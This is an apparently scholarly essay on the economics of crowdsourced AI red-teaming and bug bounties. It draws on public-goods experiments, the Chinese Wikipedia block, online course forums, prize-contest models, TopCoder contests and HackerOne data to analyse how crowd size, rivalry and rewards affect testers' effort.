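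To apply their condition for cooperation to a group of testers, suppose each member comes across a fault in one week out of ten. Reporting it lowers her payoff by 3 and brings her no benefit, since she already knows to avoid it, but it is worth 10 to each member who hasn't found it. Members value next week's benefits at 90% of this week's, and one week without a report ends cooperation permanently. Under these assumptions, the group can keep cooperating if it has between 6 and 27 members, but not if it is smaller or larger.

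Even in a group where everyone plays fair, a week with no contributions will eventually occur by chance. This takes about two weeks on average with six members and about 17 weeks with 27. Within that range, volunteers in larger groups would stop later.

This mechanism needs members who can see whether anyone has contributed and who respond together. Regulars on a small forum might do that, but strangers in an online exercise who can't see one another's reports could not. Wang and Zudenkova suggest that collective punishment might explain why some busy online communities suddenly go quiet, but boredom could also explain it.

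### Predictions for unpaid red-teaming

In almost every model here, effort per person falls as the number of potential testers grows. The models differ mainly in how fast it falls. The exceptions are people who enjoy the work for its own sake, people who want an audience, and small groups whose members depend on one another over time. If an organiser invites ten times as many people, the average number of attempts per person should drop, and a small minority should do most of the work.

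Total effort should usually hold steady or rise as the crowd grows, because a larger crowd contains more enthusiasts and a safer model is largely an inclusive good, meaning one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. It should level off well before the crowd stops growing. Total effort could fall if the work takes a lot of effort compared with what each tester gains from it.

The chance that a given fault goes unfound depends more on the fault than on the crowd. For an easy fault, Diekmann's model predicts that going from ten potential testers to a thousand raises the chance from 8% to 10%. Halving the effort of finding and reporting the fault would cut the chance with a thousand testers to 5%. For a hard fault, the first few extra testers should help considerably, but later ones should not. If no tester can expect the search to be worth the effort, nobody will look, and adding more people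 like them won't change that.

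## What experiments and Wikipedia show about group size when nobody is paid

Most of the models above predict that effort per person falls as a group grows. Economists have tested this in the laboratory for decades, and researchers have also studied two online communities in which a government or an experimenter, not the members, changed the group's size. In most of these tests, effort per person held steady or rose in larger groups.

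### The public-goods game

In the standard laboratory game, each player divides tokens between a private account, which pays only her, and a group account, which pays every member equally. In the version used in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994), players had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token earned one cent in the private account, while in the group account it earned every member, including the giver, a fixed fraction of a cent, which economists call the marginal per capita return.

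At a return of 0.30, a player who gives a token gives up 1 cent and gets 0.30 cents back. Her token earns the whole group 1.2 cents if it has four members and 30 cents if it has 100. If the return is below 1, a player who cares only about her own earnings should give nothing. But the group earns the most when everyone gives everything, as long as the return multiplied by the number of players is above 1.

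In the game, experimenters can vary the number of people without changing how much each person gets back from her own contribution. In Hume's meadow, that return falls as the number of owners grows. On the earlier figures for equal shares of the work, it is 0.8 for each of two owners and 0.0016 for each of a thousand. A tester's own return from a repair to an AI model may be tiny, but it stays the same as the number of users grows.

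In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of four and ten at returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew, but the number of players had no clear effect by itself. The return also mattered in the 1994 experiments, where groups of four at 0.75 consistently gave a larger share than groups of ten at 0.30, although a token produced three cents for the group in both cases.

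Ten people is still a small group, so Isaac and colleagues ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Most played for extra course credit, with several days between rounds. At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no noticeable difference. Groups of 40 that played for cash in a single sitting gave more than those that played for credit, so the unusual format doesn't explain the result. At a return of 0.03, though, giving in groups of 40 fell sharply over the ten rounds.

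Larger groups have more to gain from cooperating. At a return of 0.30, if everyone gives everything instead of nothing, each player earns 10 cents more per round in a group of four and $14.50 more in a group of 100. In a larger group, each of the others also has to give less for a contributor to break even. A player who gives one token breaks even if the others give 2.33 between them, which is 0.78 each in a group of four and about 0.02 each in a group of 100. Neither explanation accounts for the results at 0.75, where both advantages also grow with group size but giving did not.

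### Who stopped giving, and when

The rounds that lasted several days also show how many players stopped taking part. The software treated anyone who missed a round as having kept all her tokens. In groups of 100, about 35% to 45% of players were absent in each of the last five rounds, whatever the return. In groups of four, average absence reached 60% at a return of 0.30 and about 40% at 0.75. At the lower return, a larger share of players was therefore absent from the smaller groups. In two groups of 100 that Isaac and colleagues examined closely, 37% to 39% of players gave nothing in the final round and 15% to 20% gave everything. Many of those who gave nothing had probably not logged in.

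Isaac and colleagues also varied the length of the game, using groups of ten at 0.30. Over 40 rounds, giving fell from 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%. Over 60 rounds, it fell from 51% to 19.2%. Players in these longer games gave more in rounds eight to ten than players whose game was about to end. If they had simply been learning that giving doesn't pay, the number of rounds left should not have mattered. Only three groups, all of experienced players, played the long games, but the pattern suggests people give less as the end approaches.

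### Large groups with almost no personal return

A return of 0.30 is high for a group of 100. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested returns as low as 0.02 in *Public good provision by large groups*. They linked four German university laboratories so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash. The table shows the average share of their money that players gave in the main groups.

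| Players | Return | First round | Tenth round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Increasing group size from 60 to 100 players raised average giving by two to three percentage points, though at a return of 0.04 the difference could be due to chance. Doubling the return raised giving by about nine points. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong to expect almost nothing from large groups whose members each get little back. The early rounds support that conclusion, but by the tenth round, players with a return of 0.02 had nearly stopped giving. Groups of 100 gave more than groups of 60 at first, but their giving fell faster, so both ended at almost the same level.

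Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) found that groups of eight gave more than groups of four when the return was low. Weimann and colleagues review a later version of that study, in which larger groups gave less in later rounds at a return of 0.75. They also report that Diederich and colleagues found a weak positive effect of group size in an internet experiment with groups of 10, 40 and 100.

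Weimann and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can easily see that everyone would gain. As a rough measure of how visible the gain is, they subtract one divided by the number of players from the return. The result is 0.125 for the group of eight, 0.03 for 100 players with a return of 0.04, and 0.003 for 60 players with a return of 0.02, the group that gave least. Results from eight other combinations of group size and return supported the idea. For Hume's thousand owners the figure is 0.0006, which suggests that they would do very little digging. For an AI model with a million users, the measure is practically the same as the return, so adding another million users would barely change it. A tester's personal return from making a widely used model safer is probably far below 0.02, and no experiment here tested a return that low.

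Giving declined in groups of every size. Weimann and colleagues point to a theory that many people are willing to give if others do, and cut back when they learn that others are giving less. Such people resemble Hume's honest man, who feels like a dupe among cheats. Players could respond this way because the experimenters told them the group's average contribution after each round.

### When Chinese Wikipedia lost its mainland users

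Giving up a few cents in a laboratory is not much like volunteering for an evening. Zhang and Zhu's 2007 working paper cites two field studies of public broadcasting that fit Olson's argument better. In one, the average donor to public television gave less as the group grew. In the other, a smaller share of public radio listeners gave as the audience grew, although the average gift stayed the same. But stations with large audiences may differ from those with small ones in other ways that affect giving.

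Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied a group that shrank for reasons unrelated to its members' effort. On 19 October 2005, the Chinese government blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China without warning. Editors elsewhere could still edit as before, but they had lost many readers and fellow editors. They cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, the opposite of what we would expect if people free ride less in smaller groups.

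Zhang and Zhu compared how many characters the same editors added and deleted each week in the four weeks before 19 October and the four weeks after 31 October. The comparison leaves out the days in between, when many people expected the block to end soon, as earlier ones had. Editors' locations aren't public on Wikipedia, so in the working paper Zhang and Zhu counted an editor as outside the block if she had joined before it and edited at least once while it lasted. That rule leaves out anyone who quit immediately and never came back, so the study measures people doing less and may understate the total loss.

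In a web appendix, Zhang and Zhu test other explanations for the drop. The same weeks in 2003 and 2004 show no significant change, so it wasn't seasonal. Contributions still fell by an estimated 35% to 41% when articles in contentious categories were excluded, so the drop wasn't just a result of editors in Taiwan having fewer political arguments once the mainland editors had gone. A shortage of new articles to improve wasn't the cause either, because work on existing articles fell by 44% to 48%. Some mainland editors might have evaded the block through slow proxy servers and been mistaken for outsiders who had lost interest. To account for this, Zhang and Zhu excluded the heaviest contributors and people who wrote about information technology, and still found a fall of 31% to 40%.

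Zhang and Zhu think editors contributed less because the block weakened the social benefits, such as recognition, that they get from a large group. Editors who had been most active on the pages where Wikipedia users introduce themselves and talk to one another cut their work the most. People who revealed more about themselves, such as a real name or contact details, also made larger cuts.

Editors who wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, cut their work by roughly 40%, while those who wrote in Traditional Chinese, common in Taiwan and Hong Kong, cut theirs by only about 10%. Zhang and Zhu infer that the first group had closer ties to the mainland. But any mainland editors they misclassified would probably also have written in Simplified Chinese, which would make the gap look larger than it was. The working paper offers some reassurance, because the overall fall was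 no smaller when the sample included only editors who had used at least one Traditional character.

### Larger and smaller course forums

In *Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person*, Baek and Shore (2020) randomly assigned 6,000 students in a free online course to discussion forums of 125, 500 or 2,000 people, which avoided the problem of working out who belonged to which group. Students could see only their own forum. The course taught baseball statistics and ran for ten weeks from July 2015. Of the 6,000 students, 4,104 logged in to the course and 1,063 posted at least once. Baek (2018) gives a fuller account of an earlier analysis in *Three essays on how social context shapes engagement online*.

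Students in the largest forum wrote 1.51 times as many posts each as those in the smallest forums. They wrote 1.77 times as many comments each on other people's threads, but the number of new threads per person did not differ significantly. The average thread in the largest forum must therefore have drawn more replies. If people in the larger crowd waited for someone else to reply, as in Diekmann's Volunteer's Dilemma, the extra readers more than offset the effect of that waiting.

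Baek and Shore found that the number of questions and other requests for help per person did not change with forum size, and that most of the increase in posting came from a socially responsive minority who answered more when there were more threads to answer. Baek also found that the most active posters wrote a larger share of posts in larger forums. Average effort per person rose, but most students did not become noticeably more active.

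Each forum size had the same total number of students, so there were sixteen forums of 125, four of 500 and only one of 2,000. A few unusually talkative people in that one forum could have produced part of the difference. Baek found no sign that posting varied between forums for reasons other than size, but the only large forum could still have been unusual.

In some of the smaller forums, students had to take part to get full course credit. They posted 4.37 times as much as students who were only encouraged to take part, a far larger difference than the one between forum sizes. Even so, only 39% of them posted at all, compared with 24% of the others.

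### Losing an audience or losing fellow workers

The block on Wikipedia removed readers and editors at once. Losing fellow editors should make free riding less tempting, because fewer people are left to do the work, but losing readers makes the work less rewarding for anyone who writes for them. The 42.8% fall combines both effects, so it shows only that something else outweighed any inclination to free ride, not that editors had none. A cleaner test would remove editors and leave the readers.

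Editors may also have contributed less because they lost their collaborators. Baek notes that people who had interacted heavily with the missing editors cut back the most, and reads the study as evidence about losing partners rather than about group size. But starting an article depends less on partners than revising one does, and in Zhang and Zhu's appendix, the text that editors added to new articles still fell by about 12% to 14%. Solitary work therefore seems to have declined too, although this smaller figure is hard to compare with the main one because editors who never started articles had no such work to cut.

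Laboratory players see only totals or averages, so they have no readers or partners in this sense. Their effort per person usually did not fall in larger groups when the return stayed the same. These results suggest that groups can grow without losing effort per person even without an audience, though an audience may increase effort.

Baek distinguishes communities that make one thing together from those where people pursue their own goals, and argues that size reduces individual effort mainly in the first kind. Baek cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which online workers built a single map of a disaster. Larger teams did more in total, but each member did less. Red-teaming has features of both kinds of community, because testers contribute to one result, a safer model, but search separately and may have private reasons for doing so.

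### What carries over to attacking a model alone

Attacking a model alone is more like starting a forum thread than replying to one, because there is no question to answer or draft to improve. Thread-starting barely changed with forum size, which suggests that inviting a larger crowd would leave solitary effort per person about the same.

But students who start threads often want help with something, and they get the answer themselves. An unpaid tester who isn't curious about the model gets little back beyond a tiny share of its extra safety. She is more like the laboratory players with a return of 0.02, who gave a fair amount at first and almost nothing by the tenth round, whether there were 60 players or 100. Even that comparison overstates her return, because a token given to the group always produced something, while an evening of testing may not.

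An organiser could give testers an audience by publishing their findings or running a discussion channel. The Wikipedia and forum results suggest that a larger crowd would then encourage some people to do more, especially those who enjoy responding to others. But the extra activity in the forum experiment was conversation, so a busy channel could produce many more messages per person without any more attempts to find faults.

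## How payment per finding changes the incentive

An unpaid tester gets the safer model whether or not she helps, so she has a reason to leave the work to others. A bounty adds a reward she can get only by taking part. If the sponsor pays $5,000 for a fault, the first person to report it gets the money, and everyone else benefits only from the repair.

The bounty is therefore one of Olson's selective incentives, since only contributors can earn it. Somebody has to fund it, and each member of a group would prefer that the others did. Here the sponsor takes the role of Hume's magistrates and funds the bounty, and may gain enough from the result to pay for it alone. In the illustrative model in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), each severe fault that attackers reach first costs the software's owner 30 units, while the bounty for reporting one is about 20.

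However, a bounty pays only for success, so a tester who finds a fault one evening in ten is unpaid for the other nine, even if she has no rivals.

Payment also changes how other people's work affects a tester. An unpaid tester benefits when others find faults, but a bounty hunter may lose expected reward because others compete with her for the same payment. This loss is called rivalry. A bounty hunter can't profit by idling while others work, but she may still leave because there are too many competitors.

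### A rule for when to stop

Hume's argument doesn't say when someone who has started digging will stop. A paid tester may stop because her prospects change as she and her rivals work. Suppose that after each evening she asks whether another would be worthwhile. She should continue as long as

*p*(1 − *d*)*R* + *s* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that another evening produces a valid finding, *d* is the chance that the finding is a duplicate, and *R* is the reward. The value of any learning, enjoyment or reputation she gains from the evening is *s*, and the value of what she gives up, mainly her time, is *c*.

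For example, a volunteer might value her evening at $100 and have a 10% chance of making a finding that pays $5,000. With no rivals and no other benefits, she expects to earn $500 and should carry on. She should stop if more than 80% of her valid findings are likely to be duplicates, or if she has no rivals but her chance of finding anything falls below 2%. If she enjoys the work enough to make up for the whole $100, neither change will make her stop.

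Group size mainly affects *d*, because more rivals mean more duplicates. Once the sponsor repairs a fault that a rival reported, the volunteer can no longer find it, so *p* falls instead. But *p* also falls when she works alone, after she has found the easier faults.

The other terms can also depend on the size of the crowd. In a contest that divides a fixed pool equally among findings, *R* shrinks as findings multiply. A large crowd may make success more prestigious but harder to achieve. Oyama and colleagues treat reputation as part of the reward for the first valid report, so under their account rivals reduce expected reputation just as they reduce expected pay. The cost can rise too. They describe how platforms responded to a flood of poor reports, many written with AI, by demanding working demonstrations, limiting submissions and, in one case, taking deposits. Those measures make participation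 more burdensome for capable researchers as well.

The rule covers only one evening, although a beginner might sensibly accept several unprofitable evenings because she expects to improve. We can include that expected improvement in *s*, but it is hard to measure. The rule also treats *p* and *d* as known, when she has to guess them, often from a short record of her own. After two duplicates in a row, she might leave a bounty that would still have been worth her time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) points out that bug hunters bear search costs at each step, so *p* also has to cover the cost of every further attempt.

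### A bounty for one fault

The effect of rivals is easiest to see when there is only one fault to find. Suppose *n* people each search once, each has a chance *p* of finding it, and the sponsor pays *R* to whoever reports it first. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they are equally likely to be first, each can expect to earn

*R*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]/*n*.

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) derives the same chance of winning in a model where the prize goes at random to one of the people who found the fault. The table gives the results for a $5,000 reward and a 10% chance of success per person.

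| People searching | Chance that someone finds the fault | Chance that a valid report is a duplicate | Expected pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | $500 |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | $326 |
| 49 | 99% | 80% | $101 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% | $50 |

A person searching in a crowd of 100 is as likely to find the fault as one searching alone, but less likely to be paid for it. If a search costs $100 and brings no benefit besides the pay, people should keep joining until there are 49 of them, because a fiftieth would reduce everyone's expected pay to just under $100. Together, the 49 searchers spend $4,900 worth of time to earn an expected $4,971, so competition leaves almost no profit.

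Doubling the reward to $10,000 raises the limit from 49 people to 99. This hardly helps the sponsor, because 49 people already had a better than 99% chance of finding the fault. The larger reward helps more when the fault is harder to find. If each person's chance is only 3%, a $5,000 reward attracts 29 people, who have a 59% chance of finding it, while a $10,000 reward attracts 94 people and raises the chance to 94%.

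In practice, higher rewards may therefore increase participation more than findings. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the rewards paid in Google's bug bounties produced only about 20% more bugs a month, though the response was significantly stronger for high-value bugs. That difference would fit the example if high-value bugs are harder to find. But the small overall increase could also mean that few new people joined, as Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest. There is separate evidence that crowding causes duplicates. Research by Zrahia and others, cited by Oyama and colleagues, found that an influx of researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic disproportionately increased valid but duplicate reports on one platform.

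### Why a large crowd can still miss the fault

In that example everyone has the same costs. Gersbach and colleagues let costs vary and assume that people decide whether to search without knowing who else will. Each person searches only if her cost is below some limit, which falls as the sponsor invites more people because each expects more competition.

One of their examples, converted into dollars, has a $1,000 prize, a 50% chance of success for each searcher, and search costs spread evenly between $250 and $1,250. The chance that someone finds the fault is 48% with 10 people invited, 74% with 100, and 79% with 1,000. It stays below 80% however many people the sponsor invites, because on average only about three of them search. When costs instead range from zero to $1,000, 100 invitations give a 99% chance of finding the fault.

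The crowd's size matters less than whether it includes people who enjoy searching or whose search costs are very low relative to the reward. The bounty in the worked example succeeded because a search cost only a fiftieth of the reward. If the lowest search cost in the crowd is a quarter of the reward, the crowd will sometimes miss the fault, however large it is.

Inviting more people can reduce the chance of finding a fault. Gersbach and colleagues give an example in which anyone who searches is certain to find the fault, but searching costs most people nearly as much as the prize is worth. The chance that somebody searches falls from 31.1% with two people invited to 29.2% with four, then rises again. They show that under mild conditions this can't happen if the fault is hard enough to find. An extra person would then probably find nothing, so she adds little competition.

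A sponsor could also add artificial bugs and set prizes for finding them. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) considers this approach both when the sponsor invites a fixed number of people and when anyone can join. In the stopping rule, an artificial bug raises the chance of a paid finding even if the product has few real faults.

### A prize contest

In a contest, people can decide how hard to work as well as whether to search, which was their only choice in the bounty example. Suppose one winner receives a $10,000 prize, and each person's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort.

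If a participant puts in effort worth *e* dollars and the others together put in *E*, her expected profit is *Ve*/(*e* + *E*) − *e*, where *V* is the prize. An extra dollar's worth of effort is worthwhile as long as it adds more than a dollar to her expected winnings, which it does until *VE*/(*e* + *E*)² falls to 1. When all *n* people make the same calculation, each puts in

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²,

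a standard result that Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, derive as a special case of a more general model.

| People | Effort per head | Total effort | Expected profit per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

If ten people each put in $900 worth of effort, each has a 10% chance of winning and an expected profit of $100. If one of them puts in $100 more or less while the others stay at $900, her expected profit falls to about $99.

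Going from two people to 100 cuts effort per person by 96% but almost doubles total effort. Most of that increase comes early, with the last 90 people adding only $900, and the total can't exceed the $10,000 prize however large the group. A contest with a single entrant produces the least effort because she wins without trying, whereas a lone bounty hunter has to work because she is paid only if she finds something.

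The tiny profit in a large contest also limits how many people will enter. If reading the rules and setting up an account takes $25 worth of time, the contest can support at most 20 people. Doubling the prize raises that limit only to 28, because the extra money also makes each entrant work harder. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) finds the same relationship for projects that depend on trial and error, with the maximum number of entrants rising as the square root of the ratio of the prize to the cost of entry.

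These results can change under other assumptions about luck. Ryvkin and Drugov show that a larger field can raise or lower both effort per person and total effort, depending on how luck varies. With more rivals, it is more likely that one has been very lucky. If extreme luck is common enough, that rival may be so far ahead that a little extra effort rarely makes a difference, and people may cut back so much that even total effort falls. This might happen in a contest that gives its main prize for the most serious fault. A contest that rewards the number of findings probably depends less on a single stroke of luck.

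### How to tell rivalry from free riding

Effort per person falls as the crowd grows, whether people are competing for a prize or leaving unpaid work to one another. Total effort rises and then levels off in both the prize contest and the earlier example of unpaid testing. We therefore can't tell from records of only how many people took part and how much they did which motive they had.

It would help if the sponsor paid duplicates in full, with no limit on the total, because rivals would no longer reduce anyone's expected reward. People who had been doing less because of competition should then do more, and crowd size should stop affecting them. Free riding would continue because others would still be making the product safer. Depletion would also continue because repaired faults would still be gone.

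A free rider can contribute less when other people fix any part of a product she uses, whereas a competitor should care mainly about people searching for the same faults or chasing the same prize. If a hundred newcomers start testing a company's payment system, a researcher who tests only its login page has little reason to leave because of the competition, unless they are all paid from the same pool of money.

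What people do after leaving a crowded bounty can also help show why they left. Someone who leaves because of rivalry has a reason to move to a less crowded bounty with similar rewards, while a free rider does not. People who never use the product gain almost nothing from its repair, so if they leave crowded bounties as readily as users do, free riding is an unlikely explanation.

Secrecy is weaker evidence that participants are competing rather than free riding. A competitor has reason to hide a promising method until she has been paid, while a free rider would gladly share it and let someone else do the work. But bounty rules often require confidentiality, so participants may keep quiet only because they are following the rules.

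### What happens when coding contests add rivals

Economists have measured the effect of rivals in TopCoder's online programming contests. Several hundred people typically enter an event, and TopCoder divides them into "rooms" of no more than 20. Everyone in a division gets the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, but competes for rank, and sometimes cash, mainly within one room. Room sizes vary, partly because total attendance is uneven and some people register but don't turn up, so researchers can compare how people do on the same problem with different numbers of rivals.

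*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 such contests, counting each problem in each room separately. Adjusted for differences in skill, the average score fell by 4.6 points with each extra competitor. The typical room average was 283 points, so going from 15 people to 20 would reduce it by about 8%. The highest score fell by only 0.9 points per extra competitor, an effect indistinguishable from zero. More rivals seem to have made the typical person try less hard, but they also gave the room more chances of an exceptional solution.

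The effect of adding competitors depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and had fairly standard solutions. Each additional competitor on these problems lowered the average score by 8.1 points and the top score by 5.5. On problems that combined several fields, each additional competitor lowered the average by only 2.3 points and raised the top score by 2.2. Looking for an unknown fault in an AI model is probably more like the problems that combined several fields, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

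Even in TopCoder contests without cash prizes, each extra competitor lowered the average score by 5.7 points, slightly more than in the full sample. TopCoder still publishes rankings, which members care about and some employers use in hiring. An unpaid red-teaming contest with a leaderboard could therefore create rivalry too, so a fall in effort there wouldn't necessarily come from free riding.

Scores are an imperfect measure of effort. Competitors can earn points by exposing errors in one another's programs, so a larger group might lower scores simply because more people are looking for mistakes. Boudreau and colleagues found almost the same fall, 4.7 points per additional competitor, in the scores from before competitors began checking one another's programs.

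### Why the most skilled may work harder

In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) later examined which competitors account for the fall. They studied 2,775 competitors in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, during a period when the company assigned people to rooms at random, and compared performance in rooms of different sizes at each level of skill.

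The least skilled competitors scored about the same with more rivals, since they had little chance of winning even in a small room. Those of middling skill scored worse, because an added rival was likely to be about as good as they were, which made a close contest harder to win and effort less worthwhile. The most skilled scored better. They still had a good chance of winning, but easing off was riskier in a larger room, so a little more effort was worthwhile. Only about 5% of the observations came from people skilled enough to score better with more rivals.

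The two papers' findings don't fully agree. In the 2011 data, the 90th-percentile score fell by 9.4 points for each extra competitor, while the median fell by only 1.7. This suggests that strong performers were the most discouraged, although many of the high scores on individual problems probably came from people whose skill ratings were below the very top group. Boudreau and colleagues also point out that low scores have less room to fall because scores can't go below zero.

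The paper that used random assignment uses its results to simulate larger and smaller rooms. If a room grew from 14 people to 25 and the prizes stayed the same, the average score would fall by 41 points and the highest would rise by 386. If the prize money grew in proportion to the room, the average would rise by 113 points. A sponsor may be able to offset the effect of rivalry by adding money as people join.

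These effects come from rooms that nearly all had between 15 and 20 people. Even the simulation goes beyond that range, and a public contest with a thousand entrants is far outside it. If the average kept falling by 4.6 points with each additional rival, it would reach zero at about 80 competitors, which is hardly plausible. TopCoder also kept rooms small, partly so that large numbers would not discourage people, so each entrant in a 400-person event had at most 19 direct rivals.

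The studies also do not measure when people quit. Each contest lasted only 75 minutes, and the studies compared scores within contests, not whether people returned for the next one. They support the claim that rivals reduce most people's effort. It is reasonable to expect someone who keeps losing in crowded contests to stop entering them, but the studies did not test this.

### When open entry pays

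If rivals discourage most people, a sponsor might do better to limit entry. Earlier economists often recommended this, sometimes advising sponsors to admit only two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu found that open entry is not the best choice for a sponsor that cares about the average quality of all submissions, but it can be worthwhile for one that cares only about the best submission. Each person does less in a larger field, but the submissions are more varied.

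The case for open entry is clearest in trial-and-error projects, where people can't tell whether an idea will work until they try it. Terwiesch and Xu assume that trials add up across people, so four by one person and six by another are as useful as ten by a single person. In their model, each competitor runs fewer trials as more people enter, by the same formula as in the prize contest, but the total number of trials rises. Open entry is then always best for a sponsor who wants only the best result.

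Red-teaming has much in common with such projects, but a sponsor usually wants to find many different faults, not just get one excellent result. More trials help as long as people try different things. Ten people who repeat the same attack find little more than one person would, and the model doesn't account for this overlap.

Someone also has to check what the crowd submits. In the model Oyama and colleagues use, making participation more burdensome shrinks the pool of skilled researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search 17% harder, but total searching falls by 60%, and attackers reach more faults first. A sponsor that keeps its bounty fixed gains from the extra burden if checking reports is expensive enough and loses if it is cheap. A sponsor that can adjust the bounty generally does no better with the extra burden, because it can shrink the crowd by paying less instead.

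## Who keeps working in software bug bounties, and who leaves

Unlike with the coding contests, we can see when people quit bug bounties, because some have run for years and HackerOne publishes many of the rewards its clients pay. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, by Thomas Maillart and colleagues, uses dated rewards from 35 public HackerOne programmes, up to February 2016.

Programmes with more bounty hunters had more findings in total and slightly more per hunter. The number of findings rose in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 7% more findings per hunter, and one with ten times as many had about 26% more. If rivals discouraged hunters as much as they do in the models of prize contests, findings per hunter should have fallen.

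Maillart and colleagues compare different programmes, so their results don't separate the effect of crowd size from the effect of the programme itself. A company with a famous name, a lot of code and generous rewards draws more hunters and also gives each of them more to find. Findings per hunter could be higher there even if every hunter would do better with fewer rivals. To separate the two effects, we would need to see what happened when the same programme gained hunters for some unrelated reason.

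Their data also record rewards, so the count of hunters appears to include only people who had earned at least one. If a larger crowd left half its members with only duplicate reports, those people would be missing from the counts of both hunters and findings, and the programme would look no worse.

### Depletion and switching

Findings came fastest soon after a programme opened. The weekly number then fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, or by about 24% each time the programme's age doubled. At that rate, a programme gets 40% as many findings in its tenth week as in its first, and 16% as many in its hundredth. Some programmes departed from this average. Twitter's findings came in at an almost constant rate, and those of the social network VKontakte peaked months after its programme launched.

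Walshe and Simpson studied six programmes in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* and described the rate of discovery as fairly constant after the initial burst. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a fall of 24% between the end of a programme's second year and the end of its fourth is easy to miss on a chart of running totals.

Later findings paid more on average, so falling rewards don't explain the decline. Maillart and colleagues calculated what they call a hunter's expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of findings by the total reward for that many. Within one programme, the expected payoff falls as the number of findings to the power −0.45, while across all programmes it rises as that number to the power 0.19. The table shows what their fitted curves imply for people who already have one finding.

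| | Share who get that far | Total reward, compared with one finding | Expected payoff, compared with one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two findings in one programme | 28% | 2.6 times | 0.73 |
| Ten findings in one programme | 1.4% | 25 times | 0.35 |
| Two findings across all programmes | 48% | 2.4 times | 1.14 |
| Ten findings across all programmes | 9% | 17 times | 1.55 |

These hunters were far more likely to reach ten findings by working in several programmes than by staying in one, whereas someone who had tired of bug hunting, or was happy to leave it to others, would presumably do less everywhere. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each hunter brings a particular set of skills to a product, finds what those skills can reveal, and then does better to move elsewhere. Each hunter depletes only the faults they are able to find, so the product may still have plenty for somebody with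 different skills. The researchers advise sponsors to spend their money on recruiting new people rather than trying to keep existing ones.

Rivalry would also push hunters towards newer programmes, and the records can't rule it out as a cause. The payoff figures also count a hunter who got bored after two findings the same as one who searched for months without finding a third. The 1.4% therefore reflects decisions to leave as well as the difficulty of finding more bugs. The calculation also leaves out the effort of searching, which Maillart and colleagues couldn't measure.

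Later work with better data supports the finding that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations from HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020, including private ones. The typical programme received four valid reports a month. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer a month than those at the 25th, other things being equal. The true effect of age may be larger, because many sponsors add products to a programme as it gets older and Sridhar and Ng couldn't adjust for that.

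New code and new tools both give bug hunters more to find. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, free software for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, he proposed a way to tell whether AI tools are running out of bugs to find. If the tools had found nearly all the old bugs, he reasoned, the ones reported now should have been introduced recently. In curl's records for 2026, the average age of newly reported vulnerabilities had not begun to fall.

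### Do new programmes take hunters from old ones?

Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones launched, as we would expect if hunters leave for newer programmes. In their simplest comparison, a programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for every new programme that opened.

Older programmes lost fewer reports when other programmes launched. Maillart and colleagues compared each programme only with itself in other months, and estimated that a brand-new programme lost about 1.2 reports per launch, while one about 16 months old lost none. They had expected older programmes to lose more, since these should have less to keep people there. One possible explanation is that hunters who chase easy faults have already left an older programme, and those who remain know the product too well to be tempted away.

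Sridhar and Ng found no clear effect of new programmes on existing ones. They objected that the earlier analysis could confuse cause and effect, because companies may open bounties when they see existing ones doing well. They therefore based their estimate on the number of data breaches reported in the United States over the previous nine months, since news of breaches might push a company to open a bounty whether or not other bounties were doing well. They estimated that each launch reduced an existing programme's valid reports by about 0.07 a month, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.09.

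The objection is fair, but it doesn't account for the earlier result. If companies open programmes when reports are plentiful, a simple comparison will understate the harm from launches. Sridhar and Ng's estimates are consistent with this, with the loss rising from 0.04 reports in the simple version to 0.07 in the corrected one.

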